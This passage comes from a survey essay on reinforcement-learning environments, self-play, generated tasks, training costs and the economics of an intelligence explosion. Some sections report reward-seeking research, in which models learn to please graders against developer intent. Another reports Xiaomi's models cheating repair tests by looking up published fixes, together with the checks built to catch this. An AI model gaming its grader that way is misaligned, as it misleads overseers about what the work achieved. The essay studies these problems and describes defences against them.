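| Terminal-Bench, harder | 13.5 | 24.7 | 38.2 |

Training on the harder environments gave higher scores in all nine comparisons, by 7.0 to 14.6 points, and the largest model gained the most on every benchmark. This fits the idea that the right difficulty depends on the learner, since a more capable model should be able to learn from harder environments.

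But an equal number of attempts may not mean equal computation. In the test that removed dependencies, DeepSeek averaged 50 turns, the maximum, on the hard versions and only 19 without the dependencies. If the training examples differed similarly in length, the models that learned from harder environments saw far more text. The two sets may also have differed in other ways, because the ordinary attempts came from an existing collection while DeepSeek produced the attempts in harder environments.

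The models also learned by imitating solutions that a more capable model had already found. In reinforcement learning, a model has to find the solution itself, so it might learn nothing from the same task.

*CircuitLens* (2026) compared ways of choosing which mathematics problems a model trains on with reinforcement learning. With the set of problems that gave the best results on two outside tests, the model earned an average reward of only 0.265 by the end of training. With another set, the reward reached 0.775, but the results on a third test were worse than with randomly chosen problems. High rewards during training may simply mean that the model has little left to learn from the problems.

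This test doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty either, because the method chose problems by a score based on the model's internal workings, and that score had almost no correlation with how often the untrained model solved them. The results show that a model can benefit from training on problems it mostly fails, but they don't show that the failures caused the benefit.

### Whether practice carries over

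Making environments more diverse and difficult is worthwhile only if the resulting skills are useful elsewhere. *TRON* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies this with 520 small programs that generate visual puzzles and check the answers. The puzzles cover spatial reasoning, mathematics, diagrams, patterns and counting. Each program has ten levels of difficulty and moves up when the model's recent answers are accurate enough.

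The levels get harder. One untrained model solved 72.8% of puzzles at the lowest level and 41.3% at the highest. Harder puzzles often require more steps of the same kind, such as four geometric deductions instead of one.

Training on the whole collection raised three models' average scores on ten outside benchmarks by 2.5 to 3.1 points. Each model was compared with itself before this training, so the result shows that skills transferred, but not that training on varied puzzles works better than training on a fixed set with the same compute.

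The researchers also trained specialists, each on one of the five groups of puzzles:

| Training | Number of programs | Average on outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 52.6 |
| Pattern | 104 | 52.8 |
| Spatial | 111 | 53.8 |
| Counting | 30 | 54.0 |
| Mathematics | 131 | 54.4 |
| Diagrams | 144 | 54.6 |
| All groups | 520 | 55.2 |

The model that trained on everything had the best average, but it beat the diagram specialist by only 0.6 points. With less than a third as many programs, the counting specialist gained much more than the pattern specialist. The number of environments is therefore an incomplete measure of diversity, because only some of them teach skills that many tasks need.

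Surface appearance was a poor guide to which skills would transfer. The best specialist came from the group that looked most like the benchmark in only one of ten cases. On a maze test, the mathematics specialist gained 20 points and the spatial specialist gained 16.7. The scores are consistent with a test of 30 mazes, which would make the difference a single maze, but it is still striking that practising mathematics helped at all. Yang and colleagues think the model had learned to reason through several steps.

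Transfer can also fail where it seems certain. The mathematics specialist fell from 43.2% to 41.2% on MathVerse, a benchmark of mathematical diagrams, while the diagram specialist improved to 44.7%, probably because many of the questions depend on reading the figure. Since it is hard to predict which skills a future task will need, the researchers recommend training on as wide a range as possible.

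### Strategies that work everywhere

Diversity in the environment changes which strategies a learner acquires as well as how well it performs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example in which a program earned a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Putting the coin in different places would make that shortcut fail.

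Greater variety therefore favours general strategies, and useful reasoning is one of them. Another is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that, whether or not the developers intended it. This strategy could work in mathematics, programming and customer service.

Suppose a model has 100,000 successful attempts to learn from. If they come equally from 10 environments, a trick that works in only one environment can contribute to at most 10,000 of them. If they come equally from 1,000 environments, the limit is 100. A strategy that works everywhere could contribute to all 100,000 in either case. Spreading the same computation over more environments therefore gives the model fewer chances to learn each narrow trick, but as many chances to learn the general strategy.

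*Physics of RL* explores this effect in a mathematical toy model. Reward-seeking that is very rare before training can become dominant if the training is diverse enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more diversity this takes, roughly following a power law.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. So the added variety that makes training more efficient could also make a model pursue its score more.

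The evidence that reinforcement learning can encourage reward-seeking is mixed. Højmark and colleagues taught versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training that their grader favored one behavior while users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose the behavior the grader favored. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the result with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. These experiments compared models before and after more training, so they don't test the prediction about diversity. Testing it would require comparing models trained with the same amount of compute on different numbers of environments.

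## Whether computation can produce the environments it needs

Bowei He and colleagues' program generated training environments for about $4.10 each. If computers can make suitable environments at anything like that price, most of the disagreement between the first two views disappears, because a lab that ran short of environments could spend part of its computing budget on making more. The two inputs would still be complements, since a model needs both, but the computing budget would limit the supply of both.

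A suitable environment's difficulty has to match the learner's level, which rises during training, and its scores have to be correct. The skill it teaches should also be useful elsewhere, and the resources needed to make each task can't grow much faster than the budget.

### Opponents that improve with the learner

The oldest solution is self-play, in which a learner trains against copies or past versions of itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known case, AlphaGo Zero. The program began with random moves. Before each move, it used its neural network to guide 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, and this search usually found a better move than the network alone. The network then trained to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game. A new version replaced the current best player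 only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it. After three days and 4.9 million games, the program beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

In self-play, the opponent is always about as good as the learner, so each side wins about half the time, the rate at which a win or a loss carries the most information. AlphaGo Zero went from random play to top-level play without anyone having to design a series of increasingly strong opponents, because the computation that improved the player also improved its opponent.

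OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment showed that competition can also create new kinds of problem. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put two teams of simulated agents in a world with walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders earned a reward when no seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned one when at least one hider was visible to them. The agents could move objects and lock them in place, but earned nothing for doing so.

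After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. Another 75 million games later, the seekers had learned to use the ramps to climb in, and the hiders soon began to lock the ramps out of reach. The researchers expected no further strategies, but after 380 million games the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, so the hiders learned to lock every box first.

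Each strategy made the other team's task harder while the rules stayed the same. But people had supplied the boxes, ramps and physics, and a world with so few objects allows only a limited number of strategies.

### Courses and walkers that evolve together

POET generates the world as well. Rui Wang, Joel Lehman and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer*, where simulated two-legged walkers cross obstacle courses. POET starts with one walker on flat ground and then repeats three steps:

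1. It makes altered copies of courses that their walkers already handle well, for example with wider gaps or taller stumps. It keeps a new course only if a walker's score there is neither very low nor very high, and it favours courses unlike the ones it has already made.
2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. It tries walkers on one another's courses, and a visitor that does better takes over.

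The third step can help a walker that is stuck with a poor way of moving. One walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along on its knee. A copy moved to a course with small stumps, where it had to stand up to get over them. The upright walker later moved back to flat ground and replaced the shuffler. When the researchers instead kept training the shuffler on flat ground, it did not learn to stand.

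The researchers also tried other ways to solve courses that POET had created and solved. Training directly on the hard courses from scratch failed. Walkers often learned to stop in front of an obstacle, because falling over was penalized more than standing still. A second method started on flat ground and made the course more like the target whenever the walker did well enough. It got as many training steps as POET had used on the target course and its direct ancestors, but fell far short on the hardest courses.

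This comparison favours POET in two ways. POET had already solved all the target courses, and the step count left out POET's other branches, which also used computation and supplied some of the walkers. But the second method also kept difficulty near the learner's level, so well-matched difficulty can't fully explain POET's success. The detours through different kinds of course seem to have helped, which is a benefit of diversity.

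### Tasks written by language models

A language model can write its own exercises if a program can check the answers. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both proposes tasks and solves them. Each task involves a short Python program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out whichever of the three is missing. The proposer can write a program and an input without working out the output, because the computer gets the output by running the program.

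The proposer's reward is one minus the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, or zero if none succeed. If the solver makes eight attempts, each with chance p of success, the proposer's expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)<sup>8</sup>.

| Solver's chance of success | Proposer's expected reward |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 26% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 |

The proposer therefore does best with tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time, and it has to find harder ones as the solver improves.

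The researchers started the system with a single program that returned its input unchanged. Although the exercises involved only programs, a coding model with 7 billion parameters gained an average of 5 points on coding benchmarks and 15 on mathematics benchmarks. Larger models gained more. However, all the models had already been trained on a vast amount of human writing, so the exercises may mostly have brought out what the models had already learned.

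SCALER, the training system built by Xu and colleagues, uses more human-written material. It starts from 4,973 programming-contest problems and turns 2,739 of them into environments that can produce endless new cases. A language model writes the code that generates the cases, and existing human solutions supply the answers. SCALER accepts an environment only if several independent solutions agree.

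After each training step, SCALER changes an environment's difficulty by β × (a − τ), where a is the model's success rate, τ is the target rate and β sets the size of the step. If the new difficulty is 2.3, three in ten cases come from level 3 and the rest from level 2. The number of levels is finite. In one environment, the highest level is a list of 318 numbers, because longer cases would exceed the limits on prompt length or running time.

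Training with SCALER raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on five benchmarks from 35.9% to 54.3%. Training on two fixed sets of mathematics problems, with comparable budgets, raised it to 52.0% and 51.1%. SCALER's endless supply of problems therefore added only two or three points more than the fixed sets did. But its scores were still rising after 1,000 steps, while scores with the fixed sets had levelled off earlier, so its advantage might be larger in a longer run.

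*Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a system for longer office, research and programming tasks. After each round of training, its developers analyse failed attempts, group them into general weaknesses and generate new tasks to target these. To make a task about files, a generator invents the facts of a business and spreads them across a folder of documents, some of them out of date. The generator therefore has the answer from the start, while the model has to reconstruct it from the documents.

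Making the folder bigger doesn't necessarily make the task harder. The developers estimate difficulty roughly by adding the number of plausible files or pages the model would have to inspect to the number of links in the chain of evidence, then dividing by the number of tool calls allowed. With 40 plausible files, a chain of five links and 30 calls, the result is 1.5, and adding a thousand obviously irrelevant files would not change it.

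### What generated and hand-built tasks cost

In October 2026 the electronics company Xiaomi gave unusually detailed figures for a large training run. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for the company's larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller one. Of the $2.6 million, 43.8% went on rollouts (the model's attempts at tasks), 43.5% on updating the model and 12.7% on grading. The larger model's score on a software benchmark rose from 58.4% to 72.6% during the run.

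Those figures cover the training run but not the work of building the environments, much of which Xiaomi automated. Agents turned code changes from GitHub into repair tasks, invented longer projects, and filled simulated offices with files and software. Xiaomi also used requests from its own employees and tasks licensed from outside suppliers.

A rough calculation shows why a lab would want to automate this. Each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts per task, and Xiaomi's timeline of the run shows 30 steps. If that was the whole run, Xiaomi used about 47,000 tasks and spent roughly $55 on computation for each. At $200 per task, the low end of the usual price range Barber and Denain found, buying that many would have cost over $9 million, more than three times as much as the computation. The gap would be smaller if some tasks were repeated.

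The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that built training tasks by hand, argued the opposite in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025). They said that data and compute are complements, so a lab that spends heavily on training should also spend heavily on each task. The estimate that a lab spends $2,400 on computation for each task comes from their paper, and assumes five training runs at $480 each, with 64 attempts per run, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens. They predicted that within about a year labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task and increasingly stop using automatically generated ones.

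The argument is sound if cheap tasks are worse, but Mechanize was selling expensive ones and so had a financial interest in making it. The company's forecast looks about half right. Interviewees told Barber and Denain in early 2026 that most tasks cost less than the founders had predicted, but that a good imitation of a product like Slack could cost about $300,000, and that exclusive rights raised prices four- or fivefold. Meanwhile, Xiaomi and Apodex continued to generate tasks automatically.

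Investors and labs value the skill of building environments. In August 2026 Google was in talks over a deal for Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion, according to *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026). Google had completed a deal for the company's staff by September, according to *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. That price would be for people who know how to build environments, so it doesn't measure what labs had paid Mechanize for tasks. *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* (Palazzolo) reports talks that valued Fleet, another seller of environments, at about $750 million.

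There are better figures for Halluminate, which builds environments for financial work. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, told Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, that four of the top five American labs with closed models were paying customers, and that annualised revenue had passed the "mid-eight figures", or roughly $50 million. Labs with so much compute are unlikely to pay that much for environments their own computers could easily produce. But a company with nine employees must automate some of the work, even with help from a network of outside experts.

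Wu also estimates that the company's environments have to double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful for training the best models. That is a 2.8- to 4-fold increase each year, close to the 3.6-fold annual growth in computing power given in Alexander's review of Cotra's forecast. If the computing power needed to generate an environment rose in proportion to its complexity, the growth in computing power could roughly keep up. Wu's estimate is informal, though, and "complexity" covers longer tasks, harder reasoning and more files.

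### Can a generator teach what it doesn't know?

Xu and colleagues argue that when a model writes its own training tasks, the model's ability limits how hard the tasks can be. Will Brown of Prime Intellect, which runs a platform for sharing environments, makes a related point in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*. He says labs build environments for things their models can't yet do well, so for those things a human must know something the model doesn't.

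The strongest reply is that a hard problem is often easy to pose and check. Suppose a program multiplies two primes just under a million and gives the product to a solver, which must find the factors. Posing the problem takes one multiplication, and so does checking the answer. A solver that tries each prime in turn may need about 78,000 divisions. If the primes are just under a billion, it may need about 51 million, but posing and checking the problem takes barely more work than before. *Apodex 1.1* calls this principle "forward cheap, inverse expensive". AlphaGo Zero is an even clearer case, since it began with random moves and generated all the problems it needed to surpass every human player.

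So the generator's ability doesn't put a general limit on how difficult its problems can be, but it may limit which kinds of problem it produces. A model could practise factoring for years without getting better at law or medicine, and POET could vary gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground but couldn't add a new kind of obstacle, such as a ladder. Someone has to choose the kinds of problem worth practising, and that choice usually draws on human work. SCALER starts from contest problems, Xiaomi partly from code that programmers had already repaired, and Apodex from a list of 318 occupations. These systems use compute to build on what people have supplied, but it doesn't fully replace human contributions.

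A program that learns from self-play can miss important problems even in the game it trains on. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that had learned mainly from self-play. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, mostly by tricking it into losing a large ring of stones. Human players can learn the same trick. Self-play had left this weakness in KataGo because neither side exploited it. But another learning program found it, so computation also supplied the test that self-play had lacked.

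### Scores that a model can cheat

A generated task is harmful if it rewards the wrong thing. Xiaomi's models sometimes passed software-repair tests by finding the published fix. In one case, a model asked to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest installed a newer version of pytest and looked up how its developers had fixed the bug.

Xiaomi responded with more computation. It removed leftover files that gave away solutions and cut off access to outside copies. A "hack agent" then searched every environment for ways to cheat, and the developers fixed what it found and reran the agent until it found nothing more. Another agent compared four attempts at each programming task with their scores, looking for wrong answers that passed and right ones that failed. During the final run, confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts.

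This is good evidence that automated checks can keep cheating down affordably, since grading made up about an eighth of the larger run's cost. But the 2% includes only cheating that Xiaomi's own checks confirmed.

Some errors are harder to catch because they involve no cheating. *Apodex 1.1* warns that a task, its tests and its reference solution can all share one mistake. For example, a generator that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year might ask for a calendar program, write a solution with that error, and then write tests that the solution passes. A correct program would fail, and training would teach the model the error. Apodex's developers therefore require evidence from outside the process that produced the answer, such as a separate calculation. More computation helps only if the second calculation doesn't repeat the error, and two models trained on similar text may well share it.

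### Worlds with complete rules

Self-play has worked best where the rules settle every outcome, as in Go and the simulated worlds of hide-and-seek and POET. Absolute Zero keeps this advantage by using Python, because running a program shows exactly what it does.

Defenders of generated environments can reply that much valuable work already happens inside computers. Xiaomi trains models to reproduce security flaws in real software, using tens of thousands of confirmed cases. The model must find an input that crashes a program, and a simple rule checks whether the crash is the right type and in the right place. Finding such an input can be very difficult, but the check takes almost no computation and gives the same result every time.

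Office work is less tidy, but generators can build imitations of it. Brown thinks the main obstacle is the cost of running the simulation, and recommends simulating only the parts a task will use. To practise customer service, for example, a model may need a few records rather than a database of millions. But to leave out the rest safely, a designer has to know which details matter in the real system. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many imitation websites are too buggy to use for training.

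Skills learned in complete worlds can carry over to others, as when practice on programs made Absolute Zero's models better at mathematics. But mathematics also has exact answers, so this is weaker evidence about work where success depends on how customers or markets react. It is unclear how well those reactions can be simulated. Halluminate still relied on practising professionals to write and review the 88 tasks in its own test of financial work. The tasks are based on real private-equity deals, and the best of seven leading models scored 51% on average.

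## Whether AI-run research would be held back by computing power

Besides its mathematical results, AlphaEvolve has made discoveries that cut the training time of language models by 1%, as Whitfill and Wu (2025) report in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* This is a small example of the loop that could produce a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. AI labour finds better algorithms, which let the same chips run more or better AI labour, which then finds further improvements. Good and Yudkowsky argued for such a loop in general terms, and economists have since tried to work out whether it would speed up or die out.

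### When the loop speeds up

Tom Davidson and his colleagues at the research organisation Forethought use r for the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is 2, for example, doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as efficient.

Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much AI research, but improvements also get harder to find. When r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, but there is also twice as much AI labour to do it, so the pace of progress stays the same. Each doubling takes less time than the last when r is above 1, because AI labour grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements, and more time when r is below 1.

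The table assumes that AI does all the research, nothing else limits it, no work is duplicated and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient.

| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 29 months | 12.3 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 8 days | 1.7 years |

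Small differences in r therefore matter a great deal, and nobody has measured r precisely. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares his own estimate with earlier ones:

| Basis of the estimate | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Several kinds of software (Eth and Davidson) | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
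| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Mainly the cost of running models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Tadepalli gets r = 1.07 by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. By his figures, efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold. Counting only a company's own staff leaves out the work of universities and competitors whose ideas it used. If that outside work grew more slowly than the company's staff, the true r is higher.

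Tadepalli also thinks a single number hides the difference between efficiency, meaning how much research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, and capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. In the standard model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he treats efficiency and capability separately.

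Capability matters because people still have to do the tasks AI can't. Under Tadepalli's baseline assumption about how well one task can make up for another, unlimited AI labour would raise research output about sixfold if AI could do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90% of them.

Acceleration then needs returns above 1 for both efficiency and capability. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and both exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations. He warns that the data are too weak to treat this figure as the probability of an explosion. A firmer result is that efficiency has the lower return in 80% of the simulations. But his model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which may be the biggest obstacle.

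### A ceiling on research speed

AI researchers usually can't tell whether a new training method works without trying it, and trying it takes chips. Researchers at Epoch AI argued that this would stop a software intelligence explosion early. Davidson answered them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a standard formula from economics:

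output = (0.5 L<sup>ρ</sup> + 0.5 K<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

L is research labour, K is compute for experiments, and output is the pace of software progress. ρ (rho) measures how well one input can replace the other. The inputs are complements when ρ is negative and substitutes when it is positive.

When ρ is −1, the formula becomes 1/(0.5/L + 0.5/K). If labour (L) and compute (K) both start at 1, output is also 1. If labour then grows tenfold while compute stays fixed, output rises to 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or 1.82. A hundred times the original labour gives 1.98. The compute term stays at 0.5 however large L becomes, so output can never more than double.

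If the inputs are perfect substitutes, ρ is 1 and output is 0.5L + 0.5K. Multiplying labour by 100 then raises output to 50.5, and output has no ceiling as labour grows. The table shows some cases in between, along with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ) and is below 1 for complements.

| ρ | σ | Output with 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
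|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.61 | 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 320,000 | none |

Epoch AI's researchers had no estimate of σ for AI research, so they used one from American manufacturing, about 0.7. In Davidson's version of the formula, that value limits AI progress to about six times its present speed.

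Davidson objects that the manufacturing studies cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. And factories need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs, while fast-thinking AIs might reorganise in days. These are good reasons to distrust the estimate borrowed from manufacturing, but they don't provide a better one.

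How far the ceiling is above the current pace of research also depends on how scarce labour is today. If L is currently 0.1 instead of 1, and ρ is −1, output is only 0.18, so the same ceiling of 2 is 11 times the current pace.

Davidson's best argument is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability on the same chips. The two inputs to research, researchers and experiments, then grow together, and the loop accelerates if r is above 1, whatever the value of ρ.

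A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of these because they improve the largest runs just as much. Davidson answers that the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute over the past ten years, so the world can now run fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is evidence against a very tight compute bottleneck but not against a looser one, since research staff also grew rapidly and may have made up some of the difference.

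Davidson guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that AI companies will at some point increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

### What four companies bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ using 27 yearly observations of wages, headcounts and compute prices at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a company that can swap one for the other should buy much more compute per employee. If it needs both in fixed proportions, the ratio should hardly change.

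Their first model measures compute in operations and estimates σ at 2.58. At that value, halving the price of compute relative to wages leads companies to use about six times as much compute per employee. Labour and compute would be good substitutes, and an explosion would look possible.

The second model counts how many experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, and gives an estimate for σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

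The two models disagree because the first uses the price of an operation and the second uses the price of an experiment the size of the largest training run. Suppose wages stay constant, the price of an operation falls tenfold and the largest run grows 1,000-fold. An experiment of that size then costs 100 times as much. Companies are spending a growing share of their research budgets on compute, which suggests that compute can replace something else if its price is falling, as in the first model, but that companies can't manage without it if its price is rising, as in the second.

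Both models are reasonable, and the data can't settle which is right. If the first were correct, including the size of the largest training run should make no difference, but it changes the answer completely, which favours the second model. However, Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This fixes the number of large experiments at the same level for every company in every year, even though that number is one of the second model's two inputs.

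The first result is also less secure because a different way of calculating compute prices lowers the estimate of σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is just low enough to make the inputs complements. Whitfill and Wu describe the two estimates as qualitatively similar, but in their theory the condition for acceleration depends on whether σ is above or below 1. If σ is above 1, the loop accelerates when r exceeds 1. If it is below 1, the loop accelerates only if each discovery makes the next one so much easier that a constant number of human researchers would also cause an explosion, which they find fairly implausible.

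At exactly 1 there is no ceiling, but r has to be larger, because r multiplied by labour's weight in the formula must exceed 1. Davidson's equal weights would require an r above 2. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If a third is the right weight, r has to exceed 3, and all the central estimates are well below that. Davidson considers the returns comfortably high enough in this case. That view is easier to defend if experiments need less computing power as algorithms improve.

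### Experiments that could settle it

Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly give some teams more researchers and others more compute, then compare their progress. Since that would be expensive, a company could use AI labour instead of extra staff. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

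The survey would probably be too imprecise to narrow down ρ. In Davidson's formula, doubling labour alone raises output by 33% if ρ is −1 and by 47% if it is 0.61. Between −0.2 and 0, the range Davidson thinks most likely, the increase only varies from 40% to 41%, and no manager can guess that accurately. Multiplying labour by a hundred would multiply output by 6 if ρ is −0.2 and by 10 if it is 0, so a useful trial has to change the amount of labour enormously. Companies can increase a team's labour a hundredfold with AI agents, but not by hiring people.

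A second kind of experiment would test how well small training runs predict the results of large ones. Companies could measure the gain from the same new algorithm at several scales. If small runs predict reliably, researchers can test far more ideas with a fixed number of chips.

### How fast algorithms improve

The value of r also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, and estimates of that rate differ by more than a factor of ten. The last column below shows each growth rate divided by the staff growth rate that Tadepalli uses. These ratios are only a rough guide because the estimates cover different periods.

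| What improved | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |
| Training efficiency of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Cost of running a model at a fixed score on science questions, without hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| All algorithms combined, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.5 |
| All algorithms combined, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.7 |

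Cunningham and colleagues cite the estimates in the last two rows, which cover all the algorithms behind a model, not just those used in its first training on text. Both estimates are uncertain because outsiders don't know exactly how much compute recent models took to train. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by subtracting the growth in compute from the total improvement. If they overestimate the growth in compute, they underestimate algorithmic progress, and their estimate of r is too low.

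The first row of the table presents the strongest challenge to predictions of an explosion. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of neural network with and without particular improvements, then projected the results to the largest training runs. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more at larger scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6.

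Cunningham and colleagues show why this matters with two formulas for capability, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Researchers usually assume that capability is A × T. The alternative is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, so that better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000 under both formulas. Raising A further to 1,000 increases capability to 100,000 under the first formula but leaves it at 10,000 under the second.

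The second formula is an extreme case. A company with a fixed stock of chips would still train at today's scale, so it would keep the gains it already has and might find more at that scale. But it would lose the extra benefit that past algorithms gained as training runs grew. An r of 0.1 is therefore probably too low, but an r estimated while compute was growing quickly is probably too high for a period when it isn't.

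Cunningham and colleagues also point out that companies may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, companies would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university researchers with few chips already do.

### How strong the loop is now

Part of the loop is already running, so researchers can estimate its strength. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise a lab's research output by at least 15%.

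The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of around tenfold.

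Fourfold is probably an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues say, so the true figure may be well under 9%. But the threshold assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year. The tenfold estimate would lower the threshold to about 7% and put the loop just above it. The average since early 2025 may also hide a rise, because recent models help researchers far more than early ones did.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of ability. But it attributes the change to reasoning models, and a new way of training can speed up progress without the loop.

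A more direct test is whether AI agents can keep finding improvements by themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked agents to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. Each 1% of extra speed from human contributors cost roughly $2,500. The agents' first improvements cost less than that, but their progress almost stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. This result comes from a single run on one small model, and a better agent might get much further. Still, in this case the agents ran out of improvements they could find even though the chips could have supported more search.

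## Whether AI-run research would run short of real problems to learn from

METR's agents could measure their progress by timing training runs. There is no such simple measure of whether an AI has become better at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty. Some critics therefore expect automated research to disappoint even if chips are plentiful, because they think an AI company has too few real problems for its models to practise on.

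### No record of the work

Tom Reed, a former AI governance researcher, made the most detailed case that AI-run research would run short of real problems to learn from in *The Goodhart Singularity* in May 2026. Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubts that this would quickly lead to an AI that outdoes people at everything, including curing Alzheimer's disease and managing a large company.

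Reed starts from the premise that ability takes practice, and he thinks models are good at whatever they have had the chance to practise. A model could beat Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while being nowhere near able to practise law, and still lose at noughts and crosses. If models were accumulating a single general intelligence, these skills should have improved together. Reed also points to Mechanize, where by its own account one engineer spends a week building an environment to fix one failure in a leading model. If skills spread easily from one task to another, companies wouldn't have to fix failures one by one.

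Reed argues that AI has nothing to practise on for most work. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, AI's progress in programming would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. Programming is unusual because the code on the internet is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions, commentary and advice, and learning from these is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

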